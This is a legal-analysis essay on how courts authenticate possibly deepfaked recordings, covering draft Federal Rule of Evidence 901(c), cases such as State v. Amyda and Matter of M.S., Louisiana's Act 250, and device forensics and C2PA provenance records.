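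Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specialises in electronic evidence, told Mach that the Canada Evidence Act sets a test many deepfakes could easily pass. The Act presumes that electronic evidence is authentic and accurate if the system that stored it was working properly, so a forged message on a working phone would qualify. Friedman said that a court first asks whether an item is technically a photograph, then admits it, then considers its weight. Cheng's theory also leaves forgery to the weighing stage, but it requires somebody to ask at that stage where the photograph came from, and a presumption of authenticity makes that question easier to skip.

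Waiting also has a drawback if fakes arrive suddenly. Capra pointed out in his memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that even a deepfake rule approved for public comment in May 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028. Judges would have to manage with the existing rule for at least two and a half years after the committee decided that it was failing.

### *State v. Amyda*

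A woman in Iowa received a video that showed someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the woman recognised her bedroom, her clothing, features of her body, and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand. She identified him as Max Amyda. The police never recovered the device that had made the video and could not establish the file's history. Prosecutors charged Amyda with third-degree sexual abuse.

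Amyda tried to have the video excluded before trial. He argued that the prosecution needed either a witness who had seen the events or one who could explain how the recording was made. The illustration theory requires roughly the first and the silent-witness rule roughly the second, and the prosecution had neither.

He also relied on the best-evidence rule, which lets a party use a copy unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic. He said there was such a question because AI can now produce convincing fakes. The trial judge rejected both arguments and admitted the video. Amyda kept telling the jury, without evidence, that the video was fake, and the jury convicted him.

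The Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the conviction. It said that "bare conjecture" was not enough and that nothing about the video gave the slightest hint that it was artificially created (quoted in Capra's memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules). The second reason is weak, since a good fake would give no hint either.

Amyda then appealed to the state's supreme court, which unanimously affirmed his conviction on 9 October 2026, according to On Brief, a blog about Iowa appeals. Justice Edward Mansfield wrote the opinion. He is also the Standing Committee's liaison to the federal evidence committee and attended its November 2025 meeting.

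As Brown explains, the court held that circumstantial evidence can authenticate a video under Iowa's version of Rule 901. The woman's detailed identification of the room, her body, her clothes and Amyda's hand was enough to support a finding that the video showed what the prosecution said it showed. Nobody had to testify that they had watched the abuse or operated the camera. On the best-evidence point, Amyda's lawyer had cited widely publicised deepfakes but offered nothing to suggest that anyone had manipulated this video. The court acknowledged that convincing fakes were a growing danger, but held that speculation alone did not raise a genuine question.

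The same court had shown in *State v. Manning* (2025) that testimony can fail its test. According to Justia's *Iowa Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the officer's testimony alone was insufficient to authenticate a police body camera recording, but the victim's later testimony authenticated it up to "the second hit to the ground". Amyda's victim could not confirm any of the action from memory, so the court had to rely on what she recognised.

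Her testimony was good evidence of who appeared in the video and where, but weaker evidence that the abuse happened. Somebody with pictures of her, her bedroom and Amyda's tattoo might have been able to generate a video containing all the details she recognised. But that person would also have needed a reason to frame Amyda, and the defence had no evidence that such a person existed.

The case is a good argument against much stricter rules. The police could not find the original device, so the prosecution could not have used its video if Iowa had required that device or a complete chain of custody. A man who films himself abusing someone is likely to control the camera and can get rid of it.

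Capra, writing after the Court of Appeals had ruled, accepted that *Amyda* might count against amending the federal rules, because the court had treated an unsupported claim of fakery just as his draft Rule 901(c) would. But he pointed out that the case did not test what happens when the challenging party has evidence. If an expert had testified for Amyda that the movement of the hand was typical of generated video, the same low standard would have applied. The woman's testimony already met it, so the judge would have had to admit the video unless the expert's evidence was overwhelming. The Iowa Supreme Court did not have to consider this situation either, because Amyda had no such expert.

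Cheng would not see that as a defect, since the jury would hear the expert and could discount the video. But a party challenging a recording may have trouble getting the evidence to do so. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a federal case in California, a defendant claimed that wiretap recordings were fabricated or altered, perhaps with AI, and asked to inspect the original recording equipment. The judge refused because the government would be able to authenticate the recordings and the defendant could take his argument to the jury. That left the defendant to make his argument without examining equipment that might have helped him prove it. Capra had a different objection to the result, that it invited an unsupported claim of fakery in front of jurors.

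In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), another federal case, from Virginia, the plaintiff wanted to enforce a settlement agreement and offered a recorded telephone call as evidence. The defendant said that the voice was a deepfake. After a hearing, the court found that the plaintiff had authenticated the recording by calling a witness who knew the defendant's voice. In his note on the case for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra objected that deepfakes can fool people who know the speaker's voice.

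Under the existing rules, the judge still admits the disputed voicemail on the sister's testimony. The former wife must then persuade the jury that a cloned voice could have fooled the sister. If jurors have adjusted as Cheng expects, they will give the message little weight unless it is supported by evidence other than the sister's recognition of the voice.

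## The case for a higher standard once there is evidence of forgery

Under the present rules, even expert evidence of forgery would probably not have kept the video in *Amyda* from the jury. If a party presented such evidence, draft Rule 901(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence would have the judge decide first whether the recording was probably genuine. Daniel Capra prepared the draft for the evidence committee, which has discussed it repeatedly but never approved it. The version that Furman sent to the Standing Committee in May 2026 has five parts:

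1. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, wholly or partly, must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" before the court will look into the claim.
2. If the challenging party does so, the item is admissible only if the offering party shows the court that it is "more likely than not authentic".
3. The rule applies to items offered under Rule 901 and also under Rule 902, which lets some items in without a witness.
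4. The challenging party must give reasonable notice before trial that it will present evidence of fabrication, unless the court orders otherwise.
5. Generative AI means a computer system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic images, video, audio, text or other digital content.

(Furman's covering summary assigns the second burden to the "opponent", apparently by mistake.)

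The first part holds the challenging party to the same low standard that offering parties already have to meet. A lawyer who says only that deepfakes are easy to make has presented no evidence, so the judge would keep applying the existing rule. The drafters explain in the accompanying note that, because of the time and expense, a party should not have to start by proving that every video it offers is real.

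Capra also thinks some judges need to be told this. His April memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules discusses *Matter of M.S.* (2026), in which New York's highest court voted four to three to reject videos of alleged sexual abuse, partly because deepfakes have become common. Judge Singas objected in dissent that the majority had relied on speculation, and cited the federal draft as a better approach.

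The second part raises the standard of proof because, in Capra's view, a credible claim of fakery has almost no effect on admissibility today. He compares disputed recordings with expert testimony. Judges apply the more-likely-than-not standard to an expert's methods so that jurors don't hear unreliable opinions they are poorly placed to assess. The drafters reason similarly in the note that anyone can now make a deepfake cheaply and that jurors find deepfakes increasingly hard to detect.

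Including Rule 902 keeps parties from using it to avoid the new test. Under that rule, a page that appears to come from a newspaper currently needs no witness to authenticate it, and AI could generate such a page. A party could also authenticate an electronic file by attaching a certificate.

If the judge finds that a recording is more likely than not authentic, the challenging party can still tell the jury that it is fake and present evidence. Furman compared this with confessions. A judge decides whether the police coerced a confession, but a defendant who loses that argument can repeat it to the jury.

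The draft does not stop a lawyer from telling jurors that nobody can believe any video any more. The drafters think judges already have the power to prevent this. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant because defence counsel had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis. Amyda's trial judge could have used similar powers when Amyda kept calling the video a fake.

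### The voicemail under the draft

Suppose the former wife's lawyer gets the telephone company's records for the man's number. The voicemail is marked 9.40 on a Tuesday evening, but the records show no incoming call between nine and ten. A reasonable jury could conclude that nobody left a message at that time and that the recording was made some other way.

She still has to connect the recording with generative AI. The jury could infer that connection from the voice. If it sounds exactly like her and she never said those words, cloning is a more plausible explanation than a skilled mimic or spliced old recordings. She gives notice well before trial, and the judge finds that she has met the first requirement.

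The man must now persuade the judge that the message is more likely than not genuine. His sister's testimony that she recognises the voice would be enough under the present rule. The drafters say in the note that such testimony will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because someone who knows a voice may sincerely mistake a deepfake for it.

The sister's testimony now adds little, as the made-up figures from the first section show. Suppose the records leave a 20% chance that the message is genuine, since a telephone company can lose an entry and a phone's clock can be wrong. The sister would recognise the real voice 95 times in 100, but a good clone would fool her 90 times in 100, so her testimony would raise the probability only from 20% to about 21%. If the only possible forger were a mimic who could fool her 10 times in 100, her testimony would have raised it to about 70%, and the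 judge would have admitted the message.

The man therefore needs evidence that he would be unlikely to have if the message were a clone. The telephone company might still have its own copy of the message. An examiner might find that his phone received the file through the normal voicemail system. Or the former wife might have sent him a text the next morning apologising for what she said. If he has no such evidence, the judge keeps the voicemail from the jury.

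If there are no phone records and her lawyer merely suggests that the voice could be a clone, the sister's testimony is still enough under the draft, and the jury hears the message.

But the former wife is also willing to swear that she never left it. Furman suggested at the May meeting that a sworn statement like this might be enough to shift the burden. Capra replied that the judge would have to find it sufficient under Rule 104(b), and that a simple claim of fakery would not be enough. His reply doesn't settle whether her oath would be sufficient. Under *Huddleston*, a judge applying this standard does not assess credibility, and a reasonable jury could believe a woman who swears that she never said the words. A judge could answer that she knows only what she said, not how anyone made the recording. But the jury could infer cloning from her oath, just as it could from the phone records.

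The judge puts the chance that the message is genuine at 30%, so she excludes it if she thinks the oath is enough to trigger the higher standard and admits it if she doesn't. Colorado's supreme court left much the same question open in *Gonzales*. If an oath is enough, the first requirement will stop lawyers who merely speculate but not clients who are prepared to lie. If it isn't, the rule won't help a truthful victim of cloning who has no other evidence. The committee should at least settle this in its note before it publishes the draft, since a sworn denial is likely to be the most common evidence of fakery and often the only evidence.

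### From a balancing test to a standard of proof

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2023) took up the subject on 27 October 2023. Its agenda included a presentation on deepfakes by Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist. She and Paul Grimm, the judge who wrote *Lorraine*, had their own proposal for a Rule 901(c).

The first step in Grimm and Grossman's proposal was much like the present one. The challenging party had to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated the evidence. According to NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), the offering party then had to show that the item's "probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect" on the challenging party. Judges already weigh probative value against prejudice under Rule 403, but they exclude evidence only if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. The proposal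 would have reversed this presumption in favor of admission once there was evidence of fakery.

EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* reports that Capra disliked the proposal. It also reports that in 2024 the committee rejected several AI proposals for the time being, and that Capra cited a need for further development. The draft the committee later developed keeps the two-step structure but replaces the balancing test with a standard of proof. Capra supports that standard because existing law asks too little of the party offering the evidence when someone raises a legitimate doubt about its authenticity. Raising the standard addresses this problem more directly than balancing does.

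The voicemail is excellent evidence if the former wife made the threat, but worthless as evidence of a threat if somebody cloned her voice. Whether it is unfairly prejudicial depends on the same fact, because a genuine threat would damage her case fairly. The judge would therefore have to estimate how likely the message was to be genuine before weighing its value against its prejudice, and the balancing test does not specify how high that likelihood must be. Two judges who both put it at 30% could rule differently under the balancing test, whereas both would exclude the message under the committee's draft.

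Balancing does have one advantage. A judge might think a gruesome video is 55% likely to be genuine but doubt that jurors could put it out of their minds if they later decided it was fake. Grimm and Grossman's test would make the video easier to exclude. Under the committee's draft, it would count as authentic, and the challenging party would have to rely on Rule 403, which favours admission.

By May 2025 the committee had its own draft rule on deepfakes. It chose to keep the draft ready for rapid use if problems arose rather than publish it for comment, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* (2025) reports that members debated deepfakes again that November.

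In April 2026 Capra moved the definition of generative AI and the notice requirement from the note into the rule itself. He took the definition from a 2023 executive order because he could find none in a federal statute. For notice, he considered a fixed deadline, such as 30 days before trial. But a party may spot signs of forgery at any time, or first see a video when the other side produces it during trial to contradict a witness. He expected judges to grant so many exceptions that the deadline would mean little, so he chose "reasonable" notice instead.

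### Finding evidence of a good fake

Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked in May how anyone could meet the first requirement if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra agreed that it would be difficult, but suggested that evidence might come from outside the recording, such as from the device where the file originated or the genuine items stored around it.

He went further in a memorandum of 15 September. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, Capra proposed that the note list eight kinds of fact that could support a claim of fabrication:

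- missing or odd metadata;
- timestamps that do not agree;
- unexplained edits or signs of compression;
- a copy offered without the original file;
- gaps in the chain of custody that gave someone a chance to tamper;
- faults in the sound, or sound that does not match the picture;
- the offering party's known use of generative AI tools;
- independent evidence that contradicts the recording.

Brinsa points out that at most two of these describe anything a person could see or hear in the recording. The former wife's phone records are an example of the last. The list is a fair answer to Shapiro because a perfect imitation of a voice does not alter the telephone company's records or give the forger an alibi.

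But the party offering the recording probably has much of this evidence. The man has the phone, the original file and any cloning software, and the draft gives the former wife no new right to inspect them. Capra leaves disclosure of the recording to the existing civil and criminal rules, and the notice requirement applies only to the party alleging fabrication. In *Martinez*, the judge refused to let a defendant inspect the wiretap equipment. The draft would not have required a different ruling, although under it the defendant would have needed evidence of fabrication even more.

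The fourth item on Capra's list would help a little. If the man played the voicemail aloud, recorded it on a second phone and offered only that copy, his failure to produce the original would count in favour of the former wife. This would give people who offer recordings a reason to produce the original files. If he does produce the original, though, she may need to pay someone to examine it.

*DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a federal case in Nevada, shows how unequal the two sides in these disputes can be. A man sued over a confrontation with casino security and claimed that somebody had used deepfake technology to insert words he never said. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance footage. The police filed a sworn statement about their body-camera system, and the casino company filed a forensic analyst's report. The plaintiff offered nothing in reply. The judge watched the footage,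 found no sign of alteration and rejected the claim. There is no reason to think the judge was wrong, but a litigant with a sound claim and no expert could easily have lost the same way.

Shapiro also doubted that moving the decision to the judge would help, since judges cannot detect a good deepfake either. The article *The Authentication Illusion*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), questions the law's reliance on human judgment more generally. Capra had argued earlier in the meeting that judges would gain experience because they see many cases, but that experience will help little if they never learn which fakes they missed.

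A better answer to Shapiro is that the draft does not require judges to detect fakes themselves. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge identified some crude deepfakes but said she lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate other exhibits that made her suspicious. Under the draft, if the challenging party had presented enough evidence of fabrication, the offering party would have had to prove those exhibits authentic. If it failed, the judge could have excluded them without working out how they were made.

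That works only if somebody is in court to make the challenge. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, take a threatening message to any courthouse and get a restraining order. Judges can grant temporary orders after hearing from only one side. The other side may not learn of the recording until the order is in force, and the draft gives the judge no reason to question the recording before then.

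The Justice Department worries about the opposite, that challenges will be too easy. Shapiro feared that the rule would encourage claims of fakery, and a defendant could raise one at the last minute and force prosecutors to stop a trial while they found an expert. Capra answered that prosecutors would still have to meet only the low standard unless the defendant first presented actual evidence, and the notice requirement should prevent most surprises. His answer is convincing about bare allegations, but less so if a defendant's affidavit counts as evidence.

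### Why only generative AI?

In an earlier example, a plaintiff named Moreno said that her ex-husband had used Photoshop to put her in a picture of people dancing. The draft would not apply if he cut her out of another photograph by hand, so the court would use the low standard for admissibility. If he used a generative program to make the same picture, the court could require proof that it was more likely than not authentic. The picture would be just as false either way, and might look identical. Moreno probably does not know which method he used, but to get the higher standard she would have to present evidence that he used generative AI.

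Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, asked in May why the rule should treat generative fakes differently from other forgeries. Capra answered that generative fakes are becoming much more common, and are easier to make and much harder to detect than traditional ones. One committee member was unconvinced because, he said, litigants have long called experts when somebody disputes a signature, so courts have never simply left jurors to judge forgery without help.

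Furman wondered whether to extend the rule to every kind of fakery, which would remove the need to define generative AI. Capra was reluctant because that would change the law in settled areas, such as the authentication of social-media pages. Federal courts authenticate those pages under the same lenient test that Maryland adopted in *Sublet*, and a wider rule would replace that test whenever someone had evidence that a profile was fake.

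Others have asked why the draft does not cover all AI. Capra relied on a report by the law professor Rebecca Delfino, who argued that the broader term would cover harmless tools, such as a filter that sharpens security footage or a program that transcribes speech. He preferred a rule that missed some fakes to one that made parties prove the authenticity of ordinary evidence at unnecessary cost. He also expected standard detection tools to catch fakes more easily when they were made with older kinds of AI.

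The line is less clear than Delfino suggests. Some sharpening filters now use generative models to add detail the camera never recorded, so they arguably fit the draft's definition. Much would depend on whether a judge considered the result "fabricated". A rule covering all forgeries would avoid the argument about tools and let courts ask whether there was enough evidence that the recording was false. It would also be a much larger change, which the committee has not tried to draft.

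### The draft in reserve

The committee is waiting mainly because courts have reported few disputes over deepfakes. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January 2026 said that a party in one of their cases had challenged a recording as a deepfake. Disputes like the one over the voicemail mostly go to state courts, as Furman acknowledged in May, but many states base their rules on the federal rules.

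Capra argued that the slow process was a reason to publish the draft for comment. The committee could then watch the courts for a year and withdraw the draft if few deepfakes appeared. The federal public defender on the committee agreed, but another member objected that the public would take publication as a sign that the committee wanted the rule. Shapiro urged the committee to wait because generators and detectors were changing so quickly that the state of AI in two years might be impossible to foresee.

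Changing technology is a weaker reason to wait than she suggested. The draft does not mention any detector or require a particular method of proof, so better detectors would give the parties better evidence. Better fakes would make the first requirement harder to meet, but they would also make the present low standard less safe. The draft's definition of generative AI is the part most likely to become outdated.

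Because members disagreed, Furman proposed to spend part of the autumn meeting hearing from technologists and trial lawyers, even though this would mean another year's delay. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explains that one purpose was to find out whether the draft was needed at all.

At the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, according to Brinsa, the OpenAI policy lawyer Shira Anderson said that AI images keep improving and that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting them would ever exist. She said there is no universal way to check where an item came from because each company runs its own watermarking system, and that these systems will improve but will not become completely reliable. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material,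 and that this output now takes little time or money to make. The panel also included the researchers Hany Farid and V.S. Subrahmanian, James Horan of the federal standards agency NIST, a forensic expert witness, and a specialist from the federal defenders' offices. Press reports such as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) focused on the companies' warnings.

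Anderson and Norder both work on provenance records and watermarks, which gives them expertise but also a professional interest in methods other than detection. Brinsa treats Anderson's forecast as a prediction, not a proof. If the forecast is right, experts who examine only the recording will seldom be able to satisfy the draft's first requirement, and parties challenging a recording will have to rely on phone records, original files and other evidence of where it came from. Jurors would be no better than the experts at detecting a forgery from the recording alone, which supports raising the standard once there is evidence of forgery.

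Capra's September version added one exception, for a party who offers a deepfake to prove that it is fake, as a prosecutor might when charging somebody with making it. Without the exception, that party would have to show that the item was probably authentic, which would defeat the purpose of offering it.

By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The article cites concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. The draft still has no legal force. If the committee approves it for public comment in spring 2027, it could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

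## The case for stricter proof from the party offering a recording

Draft Rule 901(c) would require the challenging party to find evidence of forgery first, although the offering party usually has the file and knows where it came from. Brinsa argues that when a file alone cannot show whether it is authentic, the party that holds its history wins. Some judges and scholars would therefore require the offering party to give the court that history before anyone has shown that the recording is forged.

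### *Matter of M.S.*

New York was already stricter than the federal courts, because *People v. Ely* required clear and convincing proof for tapes. Its highest court later considered video in a case that began with an FBI investigation of B.W. over child pornography. B.W. told agent Martin Baranski that he had hacked into a family's security camera in 2019 and saved some clips. On a copy of B.W.'s computer, Baranski found three videos that seemed to show a man sexually abusing a girl. A screenshot of the camera's login details helped him trace the man, D.K., who lived with his girlfriend M.H. and her two children. M.H. identified D.K. and her daughter M.S., who was 14 in 2019, in stills from the videos.

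Erie County asked a family court to find that D.K. had abused M.S. and that M.H. had failed to protect her. The videos were the county's only evidence of abuse. Neither adult testified, and M.S. had tearfully told an interviewer that nobody had touched her. A police investigator testified that the family's living room matched the one in the videos, and photographs showed the same couch, painting and lamp. The judge admitted the videos and found against both adults.

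In *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, Chief Judge Wilson (2026) reversed the finding against the mother and dismissed the petitions. He relied on *People v. Patterson* (1999), which lets a party authenticate a video by calling someone who saw the events or someone who operated, installed or maintained the camera. The party can also call another witness, expert or not, who can establish that the video accurately shows what was in front of the camera.

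In *Patterson*, a shopkeeper gave police a surveillance tape two weeks after a robbery but died before the trial. An officer confirmed that the tape showed the layout of the shop, and the court held that this was not enough to authenticate it. Wilson thought Erie County's evidence was weaker. The shopkeeper had no apparent reason to alter his tape, while B.W. was facing prosecution and had cut his clips from a longer feed that nobody recovered. About two and a half years passed before the FBI found the clips. The record did not show that the county had tried to get even an affidavit from B.W.

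The matching furniture did not help authenticate the video because, as Wilson pointed out, forgers usually start with real footage and change only the part they care about. The couch and the lamp would look right even in a doctored video.

Baranski might have supplied what was missing. The county's lawyer asked whether he had observed anything that led him to believe somebody had tampered with the footage. He answered "No", but an agent who had never looked for tampering could have given the same answer. Nobody asked Baranski whether he had looked, what tools he had used, or whether he had been trained to recognise alterations. Wilson accepted that Baranski or somebody else might have been able to authenticate the videos, and he denied that child victims would have to testify. Nobody can examine the videos again, because the family court had them destroyed in August 2024, a month after the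 mother asked for permission to appeal.

Wilson was right about the furniture, but the county had better evidence. Judge Singas pointed out in dissent that police had found objects used in the videos inside the couple's locked bedroom, which had no camera. In one video D.K. asks M.S. about a "shot", and the date stamp is from shortly after she received two vaccinations. A hacker might have learned such details by watching and listening for long enough. But B.W. had no connection with the family, and it is hard to see why he would have forged evidence against them and kept it on his own computer for more than two years.

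Singas also argued that nobody could have fabricated such videos by 2022. Wilson replied that tools for making deepfakes had been widely available since 2017. His examples mostly concern altering footage of real events, which is much easier than inventing several scenes with matching voices and objects. The videos were very probably genuine, and a judge could easily have admitted them even under the higher standard in draft Rule 901(c). The majority excluded them because the county had not produced the kind of testimony *Patterson* called for, and Wilson described the likelihood of alteration as "beside the point".

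### Does every cry of "deepfake" now require an expert?

Judge Troutman, who wrote the other dissenting opinion, feared that a party could now raise the possibility of a deepfake without any evidence and force the other side to disprove it. She asked whether there are enough experts and how child-protection agencies would pay them. Singas asked whether everyone who offers surveillance footage must now call a forensic expert. She also imagined a defendant with an alibi video, who might have to hire an expert or give up his right to silence and vouch for the video himself.

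The majority's wording does not go that far. A homeowner can still testify about her own doorbell camera, and Wilson discussed whether Baranski could have qualified as a lay witness. In New York, the party offering a recording has to authenticate it whether or not the other side has a theory of forgery. Nobody used the word "deepfake" in the family court, where the lawyers had objected to the chain of custody and to possible alteration.

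For some recordings, though, the dissenters are nearly right. An abuser or a hacker is unlikely to come to court and vouch for a video like this one. That leaves a witness who can give what Wilson called a "learned affirmative opinion" that nobody tampered with it, and such a witness is effectively an expert. Wilson wrote that circumstantial evidence can still be relevant to authentication, but he did not say how much would be enough. In *Amyda*, Iowa's supreme court accepted a woman's recognition of her room, her clothes and a tattoo.

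Dollinger (2026), a retired judge, writes in *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York* that the court appears to have set a new rule. *The Liar's Dividend*, from the police trainer Lexipol, calls the case an outlier because the circumstantial evidence was so powerful, but still advises officers to keep original devices, metadata and a chain of custody. A strict rule does not help the family whose case prompted this advice, but if police follow the advice, courts will have better evidence in later cases, including those where nobody suspects a forgery at first.

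### Moving the decision from jury to judge

Other proposals would add stricter proof requirements to the federal rules. *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Capra, 2024) describes a 2020 proposal by John LaMonaca that would let any party request a hearing at which the offering party must corroborate a photograph or video with additional sources. LaMonaca reasoned that watching a video no longer lets a witness reliably testify that it is accurate. Capra objected to the expense of corroborating every surveillance video and wedding photograph. LaMonaca's proposal requires corroboration only on request, but a request costs almost nothing, so a wealthier party could make one every time.

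In *Deepfakes on Trial*, a 2023 law-review article, Rebecca Delfino proposed changing the rules so that the judge alone decides, at a hearing before trial, whether audiovisual evidence is authentic. If the judge admitted a video, jurors would have to accept it as genuine, and the judge would order the lawyers not to suggest that it was a deepfake.

She worries that some jurors will believe a fake because they trust their eyes, and that others will doubt a genuine recording because they know that fakes exist. She compares a convincing video with a client's confession to his lawyer, which jurors could not easily put out of their minds. She also expects judges to be better at judging whether a recording is genuine, because they evaluate evidence for a living and can use the same training in case after case. In one study she cites, 15% of judges accepted a fallacious argument about DNA evidence,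 compared with 49% of mock jurors.

That study tested reasoning about an argument, which is a different skill from recognising a fake. Delfino acknowledged that no published study had examined how well judges identify deepfakes. Her point about contamination is stronger because it holds even if judges have no special skill at spotting forgeries.

The proposal would stop jurors from deciding whether a video is genuine. Capra doubted that they would obey an instruction to presume it authentic, and feared that they would assess it themselves without having heard the evidence offered to authenticate it. He also thought it would confuse them to decide whether telephone calls and diaries are genuine but not whether videos are. The problem is worst in criminal trials, where jurors may convict only if they have no reasonable doubt. Suppose a judge thinks a video of a robbery is 60% likely to be genuine.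 She would admit it under the more-likely-than-not standard that Delfino intended, and the jurors would then have to treat it as certainly genuine. A defendant could go to prison based on a video that the judge thought had a 40% chance of being fake.

Capra suggested adopting half of the proposal. The judge would apply the higher standard, but jurors could still disbelieve whatever she admitted, as they could under the evidence committee's draft.

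In *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0*, Delfino (2025) moved closer to the committee's position. Her revised rule has the same first step as the committee's draft, and she no longer asks for anything extra before there is evidence of forgery, partly because of the cost to litigants. After that step, the offering party must authenticate the recording in one of the usual ways and supply "additional proof establishing its reliability". Delfino puts this burden on the offering party because that party is best placed to meet it, through forensic analysis, expert testimony or digital verification. The judge still decides whether to admit the recording. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she complained that the committee had dismissed "out of hand" her idea of having judges decide.

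### Louisiana's duty on lawyers

Louisiana's Act 250, which took effect on 1 August 2025, requires lawyers to "exercise reasonable diligence to verify the authenticity of evidence" before offering it, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2025). The act does not change the test for admitting evidence. A lawyer who offers false or artificially manipulated evidence without disclosing that fact breaks the rule if he knew, or would have known with reasonable diligence. A court can punish him for contempt, and he may also face professional discipline.

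In civil cases, the Act also requires a party who reasonably suspects that an opponent's exhibits are fake to raise the matter at a pretrial conference or hearing. A party who knows or has reason to know that its own exhibits are fake must disclose it (Louisiana State Law Institute, *LSLI Disposition Sheet for the Code of Civil Procedure*, 2025).

The lawyer's duty applies without any showing of forgery, which makes the Act a less burdensome form of stricter proof. The Act does not define reasonable diligence. For a voicemail, it might mean asking the client for his phone, checking the date and asking how the message was saved. Such questions could expose a careless forger and may deter a client from offering a fake, but they are unlikely to expose a client who has prepared his answers. The duty also applies only to lawyers, so it does not cover the many people who bring family disputes to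 court without one.

Other states have been slower. California had not amended its evidence code for AI by early 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts*. Legislators there have considered a bill, SB 11, that would require the state's Judicial Council to review by January 2027 how AI affects the admissibility of evidence, according to CalMatters.

### Examining the source device

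How well a stricter rule works depends on what proof an honest party can offer. Someone who still has the phone or camera can have it examined. The examiner first copies the device's storage and computes a hash value. She then looks for the recording where the device would normally have saved it, along with the thumbnail, database entry and time records that should accompany it. She can also look for editing or voice-cloning programs and for signs that the file came from somewhere else. For a photograph, she can take test pictures with the camera and compare them with it. Tiny irregularities in a camera's sensor leave a faint pattern in its images, and a match helps link the photograph to that camera.

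If all of this agrees, the device probably made or received the recording at about the stated time, and nobody has altered the file since. In *M.S.*, the police had seized D.K.'s cameras and computers, but the county offered no evidence from them. A technician might at least have tested whether the living-room camera produced video with the same angle, picture size and style of time stamp. A match would have linked the clips to the camera without B.W.'s help, though it could not have ruled out that he edited them later.

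People lose phones and trade them in, and an old device may have overwritten the records an examiner needs. A skilled forger can also plant false records. Even a skilled examiner can determine only what the device did, not whether what it recorded was genuine. The man in the voicemail dispute could borrow a phone, call his own number and play a cloned voice. His phone and the telephone company would hold accurate records of a message that his former wife never left. The borrowed phone's number might expose him, unless he had disguised that too.

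### Signed provenance records

C2PA, the industry standard for provenance records, starts the history at the moment of capture. In a camera that supports it:

1. The camera takes a picture, computes a hash value for it, and writes a statement that can include the time and the model of camera.
2. The camera signs the statement and the hash value with a secret key.
3. If somebody edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed statement of the changes and links it to the earlier record.
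4. Anyone can later compute the hash value again and check the signatures against a list of trusted certificates.

If the check succeeds, nobody has changed the picture since the last signature, and the signature came from a key that the certificate assigns to a particular maker's camera or program.

Capra describes two related tools. Amber Authenticate computes hash values at intervals while a device is filming and stores them on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. An app called eyeWitness to Atrocities records when and where someone filmed and sends the footage to a secure server, and the company behind it is willing to send a witness to court. Capra thought such tools "appear to answer any 'deepfake' claim", but that is too generous, because a forger can generate a picture, display it on a good monitor and photograph the monitor with a signing camera. The signature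 will be valid because the camera did take that photograph at that time. Kenner's case of the tree stump raised the same problem. If the camera records location or depth, that data may reveal the monitor. A stolen key or a fault in the camera's software could also produce a valid signature on a picture that the camera never took.

Most genuine recordings have no such record. Older phones do not create one, and many websites and messaging services remove it when they compress a file. As Capra notes, a seal applied during recording cannot help with a video that somebody found on the internet.

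Treating a missing provenance record as a sign of forgery would therefore be a mistake, at least for now. Suppose half of all disputed recordings are genuine, 5% of the genuine ones have a valid provenance record, and none of the fakes do. The absence of a record then lowers the chance that a recording is genuine only from 50% to about 49%. If 95% of genuine recordings had one, its absence would lower the chance to about 5%. Provenance records may become more common because of California's amended AI Transparency Act, which, according to Starling Lab, provides for an option in capture devices to add them. Until they are common, a court that required them would exclude most genuine recordings.

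### Who pays

Delfino's 2025 paper argues that putting more of the burden on the offering party would help people who cannot afford to challenge a fake. Forensic analysis typically costs $5,000 to $15,000 and can cost more than $100,000, according to figures in her 2023 article. She told NAPCO that the question of who pays makes deepfakes "an access-to-justice issue".

That is true when the offering party is a prosecutor, a bank or a casino, but the reverse is true when a tenant has filmed a landlord's threats, or when someone without a lawyer seeks a protective order and has only the messages on an old phone. Requiring an expert in those cases would often let the side with more money win. Many of the recordings would be genuine, and in some cases the other side would never have disputed them.

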